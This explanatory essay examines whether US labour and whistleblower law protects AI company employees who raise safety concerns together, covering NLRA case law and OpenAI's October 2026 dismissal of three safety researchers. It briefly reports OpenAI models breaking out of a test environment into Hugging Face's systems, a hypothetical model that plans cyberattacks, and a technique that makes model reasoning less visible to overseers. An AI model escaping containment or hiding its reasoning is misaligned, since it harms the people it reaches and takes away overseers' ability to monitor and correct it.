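# Can workers' collective voice protect AI safety whistleblowers? The law and the record of union-busting

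## Why employees who see AI risks might act together

Whistleblowing is a worker's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Collective voice means that employees raise a concern together, by letter, petition, protest, strike or union. Protection under whistleblower statutes depends on what a person disclosed and to whom, while protection under labour law depends on whether people acted together on a matter that concerns them as employees. Staff at companies that build advanced AI have tried both, partly because much of what worries them breaks no law.

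An early example is a letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The month before, according to Bullock and Arnold's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), news had broken that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign very broad promises not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. For Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, that equity was worth about $1.7 million, according to Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the labour-law blog OnLabor. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

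The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak duties to share it, which leaves employees among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked the companies for four commitments:

- no contract terms against risk-related criticism, and no financial punishment for it;
- a verifiably anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
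- a culture of open criticism, with trade secrets protected;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The thirteen signatories also conceded that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should use it before going public. Seven gave their names, but all four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

### What employees know, and why it may be lawful

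Bullock and Arnold argue that the people who built a new model are often the only ones able to identify its risks. Governments have other ways to find out, such as requiring outside audits and incident reports, but in 2025 the two lawyers judged that the United States had mostly not done so. Incidents in the summer of 2026 offer mixed evidence for their claim about insiders. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three advocates for AI whistleblowers, points to another incident that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks until outside investigators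 found it.

An employee can know that an AI model is dangerous without knowing of any crime. Bullock and Arnold give a hypothetical case in which a routine internal test shows that a new model, with a little coaxing, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get round, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. A prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster. Until then, the illegality of the company's conduct is "highly uncertain", and so is the legal position of an employee fired for reporting the results in confidence to a government agency.

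Employees may also object to military and intelligence uses of AI that the law appears to allow. Google agreed in April 2026 that the US military could use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Legal experts interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said that American authorities are already allowed to buy data from commercial brokers and analyze it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance.

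### Three routes to protection

American law offers an employee in this position three routes.

| | Individual whistleblower law | Acting with colleagues | Union bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom it covers** | Varies by statute | Most private-sector employees, with or without a union | Employees in the bargaining unit, the group a union represents |
| **For saying what** | Usually, that someone broke the law | Complaints and demands about their interests as employees | Proposals on pay, hours and working conditions |
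| **To whom** | Usually a public authority, sometimes a manager | Co-workers, the employer, an agency or the media | The employer |
| **Who enforces it** | A labour agency or court, on the employee's claim | The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) | The NLRB, and usually an arbitrator once there is a contract |

The first route relies on a patchwork of laws. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts more than fifty federal statutes with whistleblower protections, each covering a particular subject. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for instance, protects people who report corporate fraud. Public employees generally have stronger protection than private ones, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and private companies build most of the leading models. Bullock and Arnold consider California's general whistleblower statute the most important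 existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies, but it covers only reports of law-breaking.

Legislators have begun to fill the gap. A 2025 California act on frontier AI covers some dangers that break no law, and a bill in Congress would do the same. Statutes of this kind tend to require a "substantial and specific danger", which an employee may struggle to prove because, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, experts disagree widely about the nature and timing of AI risks. One proposal would require only a reasonable belief that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Britain has a single general whistleblowing law, which covers dangers to health and safety, and employment tribunals hear the claims.

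The second route rests on Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, which gives employees the right to bargain collectively and to engage in "other concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", as quoted in the NLRB's *Interfering with employee rights*. Employees don't need a union to use this right, and it covers signing a petition or going to a newspaper together. According to the NLRB's *Concerted Activity*, one person acting alone can also be protected when bringing a group complaint to management or trying to start group action. Employees lose the protection if they say something knowingly and maliciously false, or if they publicly disparage the employer's products without connecting the complaint to a labour dispute. That last condition is a difficulty for employees whose complaint is that a product is dangerous.

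According to the NLRB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an employee who believes the company has broken these rules has six months to file a charge, which the agency then investigates. The Act does not cover independent contractors or, with limited exceptions, supervisors. Excluding supervisors could matter in a research laboratory, where the people who know most about a model may also direct the work of others. Britain has no general equivalent of Section 7; its nearest protection covers union membership and activities.

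Union bargaining, the third route, begins in the United States with a petition for an election, which needs the support of at least 30% of the employees concerned. If the union wins, the employer must negotiate in good faith, but only on some subjects. In *Borg-Warner* (1958), the Supreme Court divided bargaining subjects into mandatory and permissive. Mandatory subjects are wages, hours and other terms of employment. Either side may hold out on these until talks reach deadlock, and a union may strike over them. A union may also raise permissive subjects, but the employer can decline to discuss them, and a strike to force the point is unlawful. *Mandatory Subjects of Bargaining* (2021), a paper from Clean Slate for Worker Power, a Harvard-based project for labour law reform, traces how later rulings moved basic business decisions into the permissive group. The project expects that abolishing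 the division would, among other benefits, require employers to bargain over matters such as patient safety.

A decision to release a model after a week of testing would probably also be a permissive subject of bargaining, because it lies close to what the NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative* calls the core of the employer's "entrepreneurial control". The employer would still have to bargain over its effects on staff. A union could also insist on terms that protect the person who objects, such as a rule that the company may dismiss staff only for good cause, with an arbitrator to decide disputes. In Britain the Central Arbitration Committee can order an employer to recognise a union, and bargaining under such an order covers pay, hours and holidays.

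### At-will employment

A good-cause clause matters so much in the United States because employment there is at will by default. According to the NLRB's *Employees/Employers NOT Covered by NLRA*, employers can generally dismiss anyone at any time unless an individual contract, a union agreement or civil rights law prevents it. Whistleblower statutes and Section 7 are further exceptions. Because the company needs no good reason, a dismissed employee has to show that the real reason was illegal.

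In Britain, once an employee has served a qualifying period, the employer must show a fair reason for dismissal, such as misconduct, poor performance or redundancy, and must have acted reasonably in relying on it. An employee in London who criticised a safety decision and then lost their job can therefore make the company justify the dismissal before a tribunal, even if the criticism met none of the tests of whistleblowing law. In San Francisco, the same employee would first have to find an exception to at-will employment that covered their case.

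### What numbers add

People who speak up alone often suffer retaliation or harm to their careers. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew thirty cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, none of them in AI. Between 57% and 67% had suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing had harmed the careers of 43% to 57%. These are famous cases in which the disclosure succeeded, so the figures may not hold for whistleblowers in general. Only 13% had reported anonymously, which Beri and Baker attribute largely to the same selection bias.

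When several employees describe the same problem, they corroborate one another, and their company finds it harder to dismiss the account as one person's grudge. A group can also keep its members anonymous. The 2024 letter showed the public that four people inside OpenAI shared its concerns without revealing to OpenAI who they were. Acting together also lets employees learn whether their colleagues agree with them. In early 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI wrote a joint letter against certain military uses of AI, and said the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

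Employees also have more leverage as a group, because a company can replace one researcher more easily than two hundred. In 2018 Google let a Pentagon contract lapse after thousands of employees had signed a petition and several had resigned. But that leverage depends on the labour market, and it seems to have shrunk. Laura Nolan, who left Google over the 2018 contract, told Fortune that layoffs have weakened the position of tech workers and that companies hope AI may replace some engineers altogether. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that Google made the April 2026 deal while its own researchers were protesting against it.

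Signing a letter with two hundred colleagues does not release an employee from a confidentiality agreement, and a company that wants to dismiss an organiser may be able to point to a document that he or she shared. OpenAI said it dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 for mishandling sensitive information; the three call that a pretext, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Organising also exposes the organisers, because somebody has to draft the letter and ask colleagues to sign it, often on systems the employer runs. Laura Nolan said that after 2018 Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder still.

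### Where persuasion ends and retaliation begins

"Union-busting" is critics' term for what employers do to prevent or weaken collective action, and it covers both lawful and unlawful conduct. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1969 that an employer's arguments against a union are protected speech so long as they contain no "threat of reprisal or force or promise of benefit". Employers may also hire consultants to make those arguments. It is unlawful for employers to threaten staff, spy on their organising, promise them benefits if they reject a union or dismiss them for protected activity. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the case law, the test is whether the conduct "reasonably tends" to restrain or coerce employees, regardless of whether it actually does.

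Whether some employer conduct is lawful depends on the facts or on who sits on the Board. Asking an employee about a union may be coercive or harmless, depending on who asks, where and how. A 1948 Board ruling allowed compulsory meetings at which managers argue against a union. The Board's General Counsel asked for that ruling to be reversed in a later case, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Employer Speech in Union Representation Campaigns*, and the Board overturned it in 2024. The hardest cases are dismissals in which the employee had been organising and the company cites a breach of some ordinary rule. If the employee did both, the dispute is over the company's motive.

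### Safety concerns and ethical objections

Employees who worry about AI have different concerns. Safety concerns, in the narrow sense, are about losing control of AI systems and about catastrophic misuse, such as help with building a biological weapon. Ethical objections are about who the customer is and how the customer uses a system that works as intended. Most organising so far has been over ethical objections, including the Google protests of 2018 and 2026. In a joint letter in early 2026, nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees also urged their leaders to refuse requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal targeting (Fortune, 2026).

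*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement with 1,171 signatories at the leading AI companies, is the large exception. The signatories warned that automated AI research could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and they asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing it down. This is a safety concern in the narrowest sense. But they did not ask any company to slow down immediately, Anthropic's chief executive was among them, and OpenAI endorsed the general aim in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Signing probably took less courage than signing a letter against a contract held by one's own employer, so the statement is weak evidence of how companies treat collective dissent.

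Some concerns fall under both headings. A Google DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune anonymously thought current models were too slow and too large to run on a drone. The researcher worried more about the precedent that permissive contracts set for more capable future systems.

The kind of concern an employee raises affects which law might protect them. California's 2025 act deals with catastrophic risks, so it could cover a researcher who reports that a model may evade its developer's control, but not a colleague who objects to a lawful surveillance contract. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act doesn't make this distinction, but both employees would have to connect their complaints to their own interests as employees.

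## The US right to act together and how far it reaches AI safety

Congress passed the National Labor Relations Act in 1935, and the Board and the courts have since established most of what Section 7 means today. To rely on it, a dismissed worker must be an employee under the Act's definition, must have acted in concert with others, and must have done so for "mutual aid or protection". A worker who meets all three conditions can still forfeit protection. The worker does not need to belong to a union. In *Washington Aluminum* (1962), which Open Casebook's *Self-Organization and Protected Concerted Activity* reprints, the Supreme Court sided with non-union workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop without first making a demand.

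### Supervisors, managers and senior researchers

The Act excludes supervisors, whom it defines by their powers rather than their job titles. Anyone who uses independent judgment to do even one of the following is a supervisor: hire, dismiss, discipline, promote, assign or "responsibly to direct" other employees. So is anyone whose recommendations on these matters carry real weight. In *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006), a case about hospital nurses, the Board ruled that a person responsibly directs others only if the employer holds that person accountable for the others' performance. By that standard, a senior researcher who suggests the next experiment to a junior colleague is probably still an employee. A researcher who decides which people work on which project, or whose reviews determine colleagues' raises, is probably a supervisor.

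The courts also exclude managerial employees, a category the statute doesn't mention. These employees formulate company policy or use their own discretion in carrying it out. In 1980 the Supreme Court put Yeshiva University's professors in this group because they largely decided what the university taught, how it graded and whom it admitted. The Court added that professionals do not become managers merely by exercising judgment in their own work. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities should therefore be covered. But a researcher who wrote the company's rules on when to release a model, or who sits on the committee that applies them, might not be protected if they object to a release.

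Supervisors do not have this right, but whether someone counts as a supervisor depends on their job at the time of the protest. Scott Bessler, an engineer, was a senior director at the data company Snowflake until August 2020. Four days after moving to a non-supervisory job, he criticised a new policy in front of about 25 colleagues and managers, and the company dismissed him some two months later, according to Duane Morris' *NLRB Affirms in Precedential Decision* (2026). A Board judge found that Snowflake "erred by continuing to view Bessler as a supervisor", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Tech Firm Illegally Axed Director-Turned-Worker, NLRB Judge Says* (2023).

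### When one person's complaint is concerted

A letter with eight signatures is concerted by any test, but disputes arise over people who speak alone, which is how many group complaints start. For some years the Board more readily protected such people when they complained about safety. In *Alleluia Cushion* (1975), it protected a worker who had raised safety complaints without visible support from colleagues. The Board reasoned that Congress had made safe workplaces a matter of public interest, so it would assume that the others agreed unless they said otherwise.

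The Board abandoned that presumption in 1984, in *Meyers Industries*, where an employee had refused to drive an unsafe vehicle. The Board ruled that he had acted only for himself and that the importance of safety did not change that. When the case came back in 1986, the Board added that a lone employee does act in concert when trying "to initiate or to induce or to prepare for group action", or when bringing "truly group complaints" to management. This is still the definition, and the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, adopted it in *Miller Plastic Products Inc v. NLRB* (2025). An AI researcher who alone warns management about a model therefore can't rely on the seriousness of the warning to make it concerted action.

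The Board has changed its mind about how much evidence of group purpose it needs. In *Alstate Maintenance* (2019), a supervisor told four airport baggage porters that a soccer team wanted help with its equipment. One of them replied that they had done a similar job the year before without getting a tip, and when the van arrived they all walked away. The Board called the remark a mere comment, and listed five facts that would suggest a speaker at a meeting was trying to start group action:

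- the employer had called the meeting to announce a decision about pay, hours or other working conditions;
- the decision affected several of the people present;
- the speaker protested, and did not merely ask how the decision would work;
- the protest was about the effect on the workforce, not only on the speaker;
- the meeting was the first chance to respond, so the speaker could not have consulted colleagues beforehand.

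Tascha Shahriari-Parsa, a government lawyer writing in a personal capacity on the OnLabor blog, objected that organising rarely begins with a plan. Workers first say "this sucks", and they think of acting only after enough of them have said it.

In August 2023 the Board overruled *Alstate* in the case of Ronald Vincer, who made parts at a Pennsylvania plastics plant. At a staff meeting in March 2020, Vincer complained that the plant lacked precautions against COVID-19 and should not be open. Eight days later the company fired him for "poor attitude, talking, and lack of profit". The Board returned to weighing all the circumstances, but noted that Vincer would also have met the *Alstate* test.

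The Third Circuit agreed that Vincer had acted in concert because some colleagues had voiced the same doubts, even though nobody had authorised him to speak and no group action followed. The judges used a hypothetical about shoes that an employer provides. A complaint that they are uncomfortable is probably a personal gripe, while a complaint that safety shoes fail to prevent injuries may well come under the Act. But the court sent part of the case back because the Board had not properly dealt with evidence that the company would have fired Vincer anyway.

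Three recent outcomes at other workplaces show how the definition applies. Bessler told the Snowflake meeting that colleagues had discussed his concerns with him, said "we", and heard other engineers echo him. The Board protected him. In May 2026, the Board rejected the case of Ellen Shen, an Apple developer who had sent co-workers mass emails and Slack messages about her own problems with management (Bloomberg Law, *NLRB Affirms Apple Is Clear of Ex-Developer's Labor Law Charges*, 2026). NLRB lawyers found nothing unlawful in the dismissal of two nurses after a dispute over shared isolation gowns in 2020. The two had talked about the gowns, but there was no sign that they were preparing to act together.

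### Acting for "mutual aid or protection"

Even when workers act together, the Act protects them only if their purpose qualifies. The leading case is *Eastex* (1978). Employees at a Texas paper mill wanted to hand out a newsletter that criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. It also urged employees to oppose adding the state's "right-to-work" law, which bans compulsory union membership, to a revised state constitution. The Supreme Court ruled that they could hand it out. Employees may try to "improve their lot as employees" through politics, the courts or the press, as well as by asking their own employer. But the Court also warned that some causes are too remotely connected to employees' interests for the Act to cover.

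The NLRB judges the connection objectively. In *American Federation for Children, Inc* (2023), it repeated that an employee's motive is irrelevant both to whether an action was concerted and to whether it was for mutual aid. AI safety researchers who care mostly about the public can therefore still be protected, provided that what they ask for would, on its face, improve their own working lives.

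Employees may lose legal protection when they speak only for other people. The nursing home in the NLRB's *Orchard Park Health Care Center, Inc* (2004) had no air conditioning, and four residents were hospitalized with dehydration during a heat wave. Boggs's *Orchard Park Health Care Center* notes that the staff had no bottled water either. After talking with colleagues about the heat, two nurses called a state hotline for complaints about patient care. A judge found the call protected, but the Board disagreed because the nurses had reported a danger to residents rather than a grievance of their own. They would have had a much better case if they had also mentioned the heat they were working in.

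The Board drew a similar line in *Five Star Transportation* (2007). A Massachusetts school district was about to give its bus contract to a new company, and drivers working for the old one wrote to the district to object. The new company then refused to consider them for jobs. The Board protected six drivers whose letters dealt with the drivers' pay and conditions, but not those who had written only about the safety of the children. The First Circuit appeals court upheld the finding for the six in *Transportation Div., et al v. NLRB* (2008).

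Employees have a stronger claim to legal protection when a danger to the public is also a problem at work. In one NLRB case from Cincinnati, Ohio, a company fired a school bus driver after she went on television to describe pupils who kicked, struck and spat at drivers. The agency found her protected because the hazard was to the drivers. In 2007 the Board also protected a Las Vegas nurse whose hospital had fired her for publicly linking short staffing to patient care. Patients' welfare was a large part of her complaint, but staffing levels also determined how hard she and her colleagues had to work.

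The Act can protect employees who act together to help outsiders. In *American Federation for Children*, Sarah Raybon, who worked for a school-choice charity, urged colleagues to press for the rehiring of a former co-worker who was waiting for a work permit. The Board held that this was for mutual aid even if the co-worker did not count as an employee under the Act. It relied on a 1941 ruling about workers at a chocolate company who had publicly sided with dairy farmers. In that ruling, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the Act covers such action if it may also bring the employees something in return, such as the outsiders' future support, but not if it can benefit only the outsiders.

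AI company staff who campaigned for better treatment of data-labeling contractors would fit this reasoning. A campaign for the public fits it less well, since it's hard to say what the public would do for the staff in return. According to the Montana Department of Labor & Industry, one Board member thought the point about non-employees was not binding because the majority had already found that the co-worker was an employee.

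According to the same decision, the Board has repeatedly treated protests over the appointment or removal of a supervisor as mutual aid, because supervisors affect the working conditions of everyone under them. A safety team could therefore object together to the dismissal of its head, although the head would have little protection.

### Is the safety of the product a working condition?

Safety researchers can argue that problems with the product are also problems with their working conditions. If management allows one week to test whether a model will help with cyberattacks, the testers face an impossible workload and pressure to approve what they have not checked. They may also take the blame after a disaster. The *Snowflake* decision of September 2026 supports part of this argument. Bessler had criticised a new procedure for approving code changes, which the company called a "purely business/entrepreneurial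 decision" outside the Act. The Board disagreed, because engineers who accidentally broke the rules might get lower evaluations and bonuses, and because the extra reviews would burden senior staff who were already stretched. All three members, two Republicans and a Democrat, joined the decision. Rules for testing and approving an AI model could affect its testers in the same ways.

Employers can reply that looking after residents was the nurses' job in *Orchard Park*, and the Board still found their call unprotected. If product quality counted as a working condition for everyone whose job is to ensure it, the Act would cover any complaint by a food inspector about food or by an editor about a book, and the limit in *Eastex* would mean very little. A company could also point out that what to release and when is a decision about the business itself, which it doesn't even have to bargain over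 with a union.

Under existing law, employers are right that Section 7 does not protect an objection only to the release itself, but it can protect a complaint about how the release schedule affects the employees who must carry it out. Arguing that staff would also suffer in a catastrophe does little to help them, because they would suffer as members of the public, and Section 7 protects their interests as employees.

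### Disloyalty

An employee who meets all the tests above can still lose protection by attacking the employer's product. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), television technicians in North Carolina were disputing a new contract with their station. They handed out leaflets that ridiculed its programmes as second-rate but did not mention the dispute. The station fired ten of them, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals. The Court said the leaflets publicly attacked the product in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation and reduce its income".

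Mentioning the dispute helps, but courts disagree about how much. In *DirecTV* (2016), satellite television installers in Florida had lost pay when customers declined to have their receivers connected to a telephone line. They told a local news programme about the pay rule and said that managers had told them to mislead customers. Their employer fired 26 of them. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Board's finding that the firings were unlawful. The interview had embarrassed the companies, but it arose from a pay dispute, and the installers had not knowingly lied.

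The full Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other Midwestern and Southern states, gave workers less protection a year later in *MikLin*. Workers at a group of Jimmy John's sandwich shops wanted paid sick leave. They put up posters showing two identical sandwiches, one supposedly made by a healthy worker and the other by a sick one, and asked customers to spot the difference. The owner fired six of them. The Board had found the campaign protected because it was connected to the demand for sick leave and the workers had acted without malice. The court disagreed, holding that a claim that the food might make customers ill was so damaging, and so likely to outlast the dispute, that the owner could fire the campaign's organisers.

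A public warning that an AI model is dangerous is more like the sandwich poster than the television interview, because it is entirely about the danger. The company may also be able to choose the more favourable court, since the Act lets it challenge a Board order in any circuit where it does business. A company that sells access to a model over the internet does business in all of them.

Workers can also lose protection by making maliciously false statements, though not by making an honest mistake. In *TNT Logistics* (2006), truck drivers sent their employer's main client a letter accusing managers of making staff falsify records. KMM (2006) explains that appeals to customers about working conditions are usually protected, but the Board upheld the drivers' dismissal because the letter included maliciously false statements.

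### When the employer gives another reason

Companies seldom admit to firing anyone for a protest. When the employer gives another reason, the Board applies a test from *Wright Line* (1980), which the Supreme Court approved in 1983. The General Counsel, the agency's chief prosecutor, must show that the employee engaged in protected activity, that the employer knew, and that hostility to the activity was part of the reason for the dismissal. The employer then wins if it proves it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This defence fails if the stated reason was false or was not the employer's actual reason.

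For decades the Board used more forgiving tests for employees who swore at managers or insulted colleagues during a protest. It replaced them with *Wright Line* in 2020 and restored them in 2023. On 23 September 2026, in *Lion Elastomers III*, it went back to *Wright Line*, reasoning that the 2023 ruling had not survived an appeals court's decision to set it aside. Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct* (2026) describes these grounds as mostly procedural. Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions* adds that this leaves some doubt about what the members think of the issue itself. Nutter's *NLRB Reinstates General Motors Standard for Misconduct During Protected Activity* (2026) advises employers that they may now punish an employee who threatens a supervisor while raising a grievance, if they would punish the same conduct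 in any other setting.

*St. Anthony Community Hospital*, decided in March 2026, is the more instructive case for AI researchers, who are more likely to be accused of leaking than of swearing. The hospital concluded that a radiology technician, who was a leading union organiser, had looked up the records of a patient she was not treating and told a relative about his condition. A judge found that the hospital was using this as a pretext, but the Board reversed that finding by two votes to one. According to Duane Morris, the manager who reported the breach knew nothing of the technician's union work, an audit confirmed that she had opened the file, and the hospital had dismissed other people for similar breaches. The hospital had to prove only that it reasonably believed she had disclosed the information, not that she had done so. The dissenting member argued that the investigation had ignored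 "easily obtainable evidence" in the technician's favour, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026).

Employers do lose such cases when their explanations shift. In May 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld a finding against a company that had fired the employee who made a salary-sharing spreadsheet (NLRB, 2026). The company had changed its reasons for the dismissal, and the court believed none of them.

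### One letter in four versions

Suppose eight researchers on a company's safety team, none of them a supervisor, learn that management has cut the testing time for a new model from six weeks to one. They decide to write a letter. How likely the law is to protect them depends on what they write and whom they send it to.

They could write to management about their own position, explaining that they cannot do six weeks of work in one. They fear poor reviews if the tests miss something and dismissal if they refuse to sign off, so they would ask for more time and a promise of no reprisals. The Act very likely protects this letter because it is a group complaint about workload and discipline, close to the one in *Snowflake*. It would make no difference if all eight privately cared more about the public than about their hours. The company could still refuse their requests and release the model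 on schedule.

Now suppose they write only about danger to the public, warning that the model might help somebody make a biological weapon and that the company should wait. This letter is just as concerted and more important, but on the reasoning of *Orchard Park* and *Five Star*, Section 7 probably would not protect it, whether they sent it to management or to a government agency. Whistleblower law might still cover them, particularly California's 2025 act on catastrophic risks. Adding a paragraph about how the schedule affects their own work would improve their position under Section 7, because the Board objected in both cases that the employees had left their own interests out.

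If the eight instead publish a letter telling customers that the model is unsafe and that nobody should buy it, the company could probably dismiss them lawfully under *Jefferson Standard*. They would do better to present the warning as part of a dispute over testing time, say only what they know to be true, and leave out the advice to customers. The D.C. Circuit might well protect that version, but the Eighth Circuit might not, because the letter would still claim that the product is dangerous.

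The riskiest version of the letter has the company's confidential test results attached. Even if the letter is entirely about workload, the company can say that it dismissed the researchers for the attachment, and *St. Anthony* shows that this defence can succeed against a known organiser. The researchers would need evidence of pretext, such as colleagues having shared similar documents without punishment or managers having already planned to remove them. They could also argue that the hospital in *St. Anthony* learned of its breach from someone unconnected with the union, whereas a company that finds the leak inside a protest letter is reacting to the leak and the protest at once. Describing the problem in general terms, without the results, would be far safer, although readers might find the letter less convincing.

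The eight researchers should probably also write and circulate their draft on their own devices and in their own time. Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row* reports that in a later ruling, in October 2026, the Board upheld a Tesla rule that restricted employees' use of company technology at a New York plant where workers were organising.

### Bringing a charge

Employees cannot sue over a breach of Section 7. If they file a charge within the six-month limit, one of the Board's regional offices investigates it at no cost to them, and the General Counsel decides whether to prosecute. If the General Counsel declines, the employee can appeal only to the General Counsel's office, and no court will review the decision. If the case goes ahead, government lawyers present it to an administrative law judge. The losing side can appeal to the Board and then to a federal appeals court.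 If an employer does not obey the Board's order, the Board must ask that court to enforce it.

This process takes years. The NLRB's docket for *Snowflake, Inc* shows a charge filed in March 2021, a judge's ruling in September 2023 and a Board decision in September 2026. A month later, the company asked for reconsideration while the case was also before an appeals court. By then, some six years had passed since the dismissal. The General Counsel can ask a federal judge to order temporary reinstatement in the meantime, but since a 2024 Supreme Court decision involving Starbucks, she has had to meet the same strict test as anyone else seeking an injunction.

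An employee who wins can get the job back, along with lost pay. The Board subtracts from that pay whatever the employee earned elsewhere or could have earned with a reasonable effort to find work. It does not impose fines or award damages for distress. A researcher on $400,000 a year who spends three months out of work and then finds a post at the same salary would receive about $100,000 in back pay plus interest, however long the case lasted. Lost equity could be worth far more, and in *Snowflake* the Board ordered compensation for lost benefits that may include stock options.

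Since *Thryv* (2022), the Board has also ordered employers to pay for other direct or foreseeable financial harm, such as the cost of borrowing to cover bills. Carey (2026) wrote in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* that courts had repeatedly struck these remedies down. The Ninth Circuit, however, upheld them in 2025 in a case involving the retailer Macy's. That court covers California, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters.

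### The Board since 2025

The Board has five seats and needs three members to decide cases. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed a member, Gwynne Wilcox, although the Act allows removal only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. That left two members, and the Board spent most of 2025 without a quorum, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Back in Business* (2026). An appeals court upheld the dismissal in December 2025, and the Supreme Court ruled on removal protections in June 2026. Wilcox has not returned; in October the NLRB's website listed James Murphy as chairman and David Prouty, Scott Mayer and James Macy as members.

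The Board resumed issuing decisions once it had three members again, but by custom it takes three votes to overturn a precedent, and only two members were Republicans. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed two nominees, including the Board's third Republican, according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*. The Board issued *Lion Elastomers III* within weeks.

Crystal Carey, the General Counsel since January 2026, decides which cases the Board hears (JD Supra's *NLRB's General Counsel Signals New Priorities* (2026) gives the dates). In a memorandum of 26 August, she listed precedents that she wants the Board to reconsider, including *Miller Plastic*, *Thryv* and a 2023 ruling on severance agreements. If the Board went back to something like *Alstate*, the change would mostly hurt the person who speaks up at a meeting before anyone has thought of writing a letter, and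 would hardly affect a letter with eight signatures. The courts might also resist such a ruling. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what a statute means, so the Third Circuit reached its own reading of "concerted" in Vincer's case.

The older rulings still bind for now, as Jackson Lewis (2026) tells employers. Blank Rome (2026) notes that Carey told regional offices to keep prosecuting under existing law, apparently to avoid a logjam. Her memorandum puts the backlog first. Her staff had finished investigating 9,247 cases that were pending when she arrived, which cut the number awaiting a decision in the regional offices by more than half.

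## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The three researchers call that a pretext and say OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or for working closely with outside researchers. No court appears to have tested either account, and OpenAI has kept most of the evidence private.

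### From the petition to the dismissals

About a third of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 worked at OpenAI. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the open letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after losing their jobs, puts the number of OpenAI signatories at 394. It also credits Wang with coining the term "pacing", which means slowing the most advanced work so that safety can catch up. The letter does not otherwise connect the petition to the dismissals. OpenAI had endorsed the petition's general aim, and the dismissals came more than two months later. The petition may have made Wang better known as an advocate, but there is no public evidence that it led to her dismissal.

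The researchers' work in August and September matters more. OpenAI had let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the Hugging Face attack. METR is a nonprofit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research studies AI safety. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published its report in late August. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees.

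Meanwhile, OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak. On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, had published an article about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, the technique was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning steps less visible to people. Many safety researchers rely on those steps to see what a model is trying to do. Korbak and Balesni worked on keeping the steps readable, and Balesni was seeking commitments on this from several companies. The Wall Street Journal said all three researchers had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep AI systems open to scrutiny.

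In September OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team reportedly found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Free Press Journal reports that the company suspected the three of passing Greenblatt details of its model designs. OpenAI was already worried about security because the authorities had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

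### Where the two accounts differ

The three published their letter on 8 October, addressed to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The company answered on X the next day. It said a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of "clear policies", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

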